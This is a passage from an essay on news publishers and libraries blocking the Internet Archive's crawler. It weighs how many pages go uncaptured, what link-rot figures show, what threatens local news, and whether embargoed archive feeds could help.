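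Publishers could also license access to checkers, perhaps through an account for fact-checking organisations or a paid feed for their software. This would let the software get past paywalls. It wouldn't help anyone who suspects that the publisher has changed the article, because the publisher would still supply the text.

The third premise therefore holds fairly well for online local news in the United States, but much less well for printed papers or British websites. Most of the substitutes preserve evidence for researchers who can wait, but do little for someone who wants to check an answer today.

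### Pages that nobody saved

A missing capture can be permanent. Suppose a local news site publishes 20 articles a day and blocks the Archive for two years, a total of 14,600 articles. If the site then lifts the block, the Archive can save whatever is still online, but only in its current wording and with a capture date up to two years after publication. If the site closes first, the Archive may not be able to save any of the articles.

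Pages disappear often enough for this to matter. The Pew Research Center (2024) found that 38% of pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later, counting a page as lost only when the error clearly meant that the page or its server was gone. When the Archive checked Pew's pages, 18% were still live but had no copy in the Wayback Machine. The Archive can still save those pages if their owners allow it, but it lists log-ins, paywalls and blocks on bots among the obstacles.

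Based on the sample's figures, the Archive has saved about 60% of the dead pages overall and about 40% of those from 2013. Its help page says it has saved roughly 15% of the pages that would otherwise have vanished, but that 15% is a share of all the pages in the sample.

Local news is especially at risk. Masnick notes that more than 2,100 American newspapers have closed since 2004. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with little local journalism, said in a petition reported by Nieman Lab that he relies heavily on saved articles from outlets that have since closed. When the media company VICE announced that it would stop publishing on its website, the Archive already had thousands of captures and its staff quickly made more, according to Nieman Reports' *Saving the First Draft of History*. If VICE had blocked the Archive for years, the staff would have had to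 start from nothing.

A digitised newspaper is safer than a web-only one because the paper or microfilm usually survives. If a county library blocks every crawler and its website later fails, the library can usually scan the newspaper again. Readers lose access in the meantime, which can matter a great deal to someone with a deadline. Blocking by libraries therefore threatens the record less than blocking by news publishers does, except for material that libraries hold only in digital form, such as recent theses, datasets and collections of saved web pages.

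The harm also depends on whether a publisher stops the Archive from copying a page or only from displaying it. If the Archive has a copy but hides it, a later agreement can open it again. Scholarly publishing already works partly this way through CLOCKSS, an archive run by libraries and publishers that keeps journals out of public view and releases them if no publisher offers them any longer. An anonymous Techdirt commenter, a site administrator who has spent years fighting AI crawlers, suggests something similar for news. Publishers would give the Internet Archive a private feed and set a date before which nobody else could read it. Until then, neither AI companies nor people checking that week's chatbot answers could use the articles, but the articles would still exist when the embargo ended.
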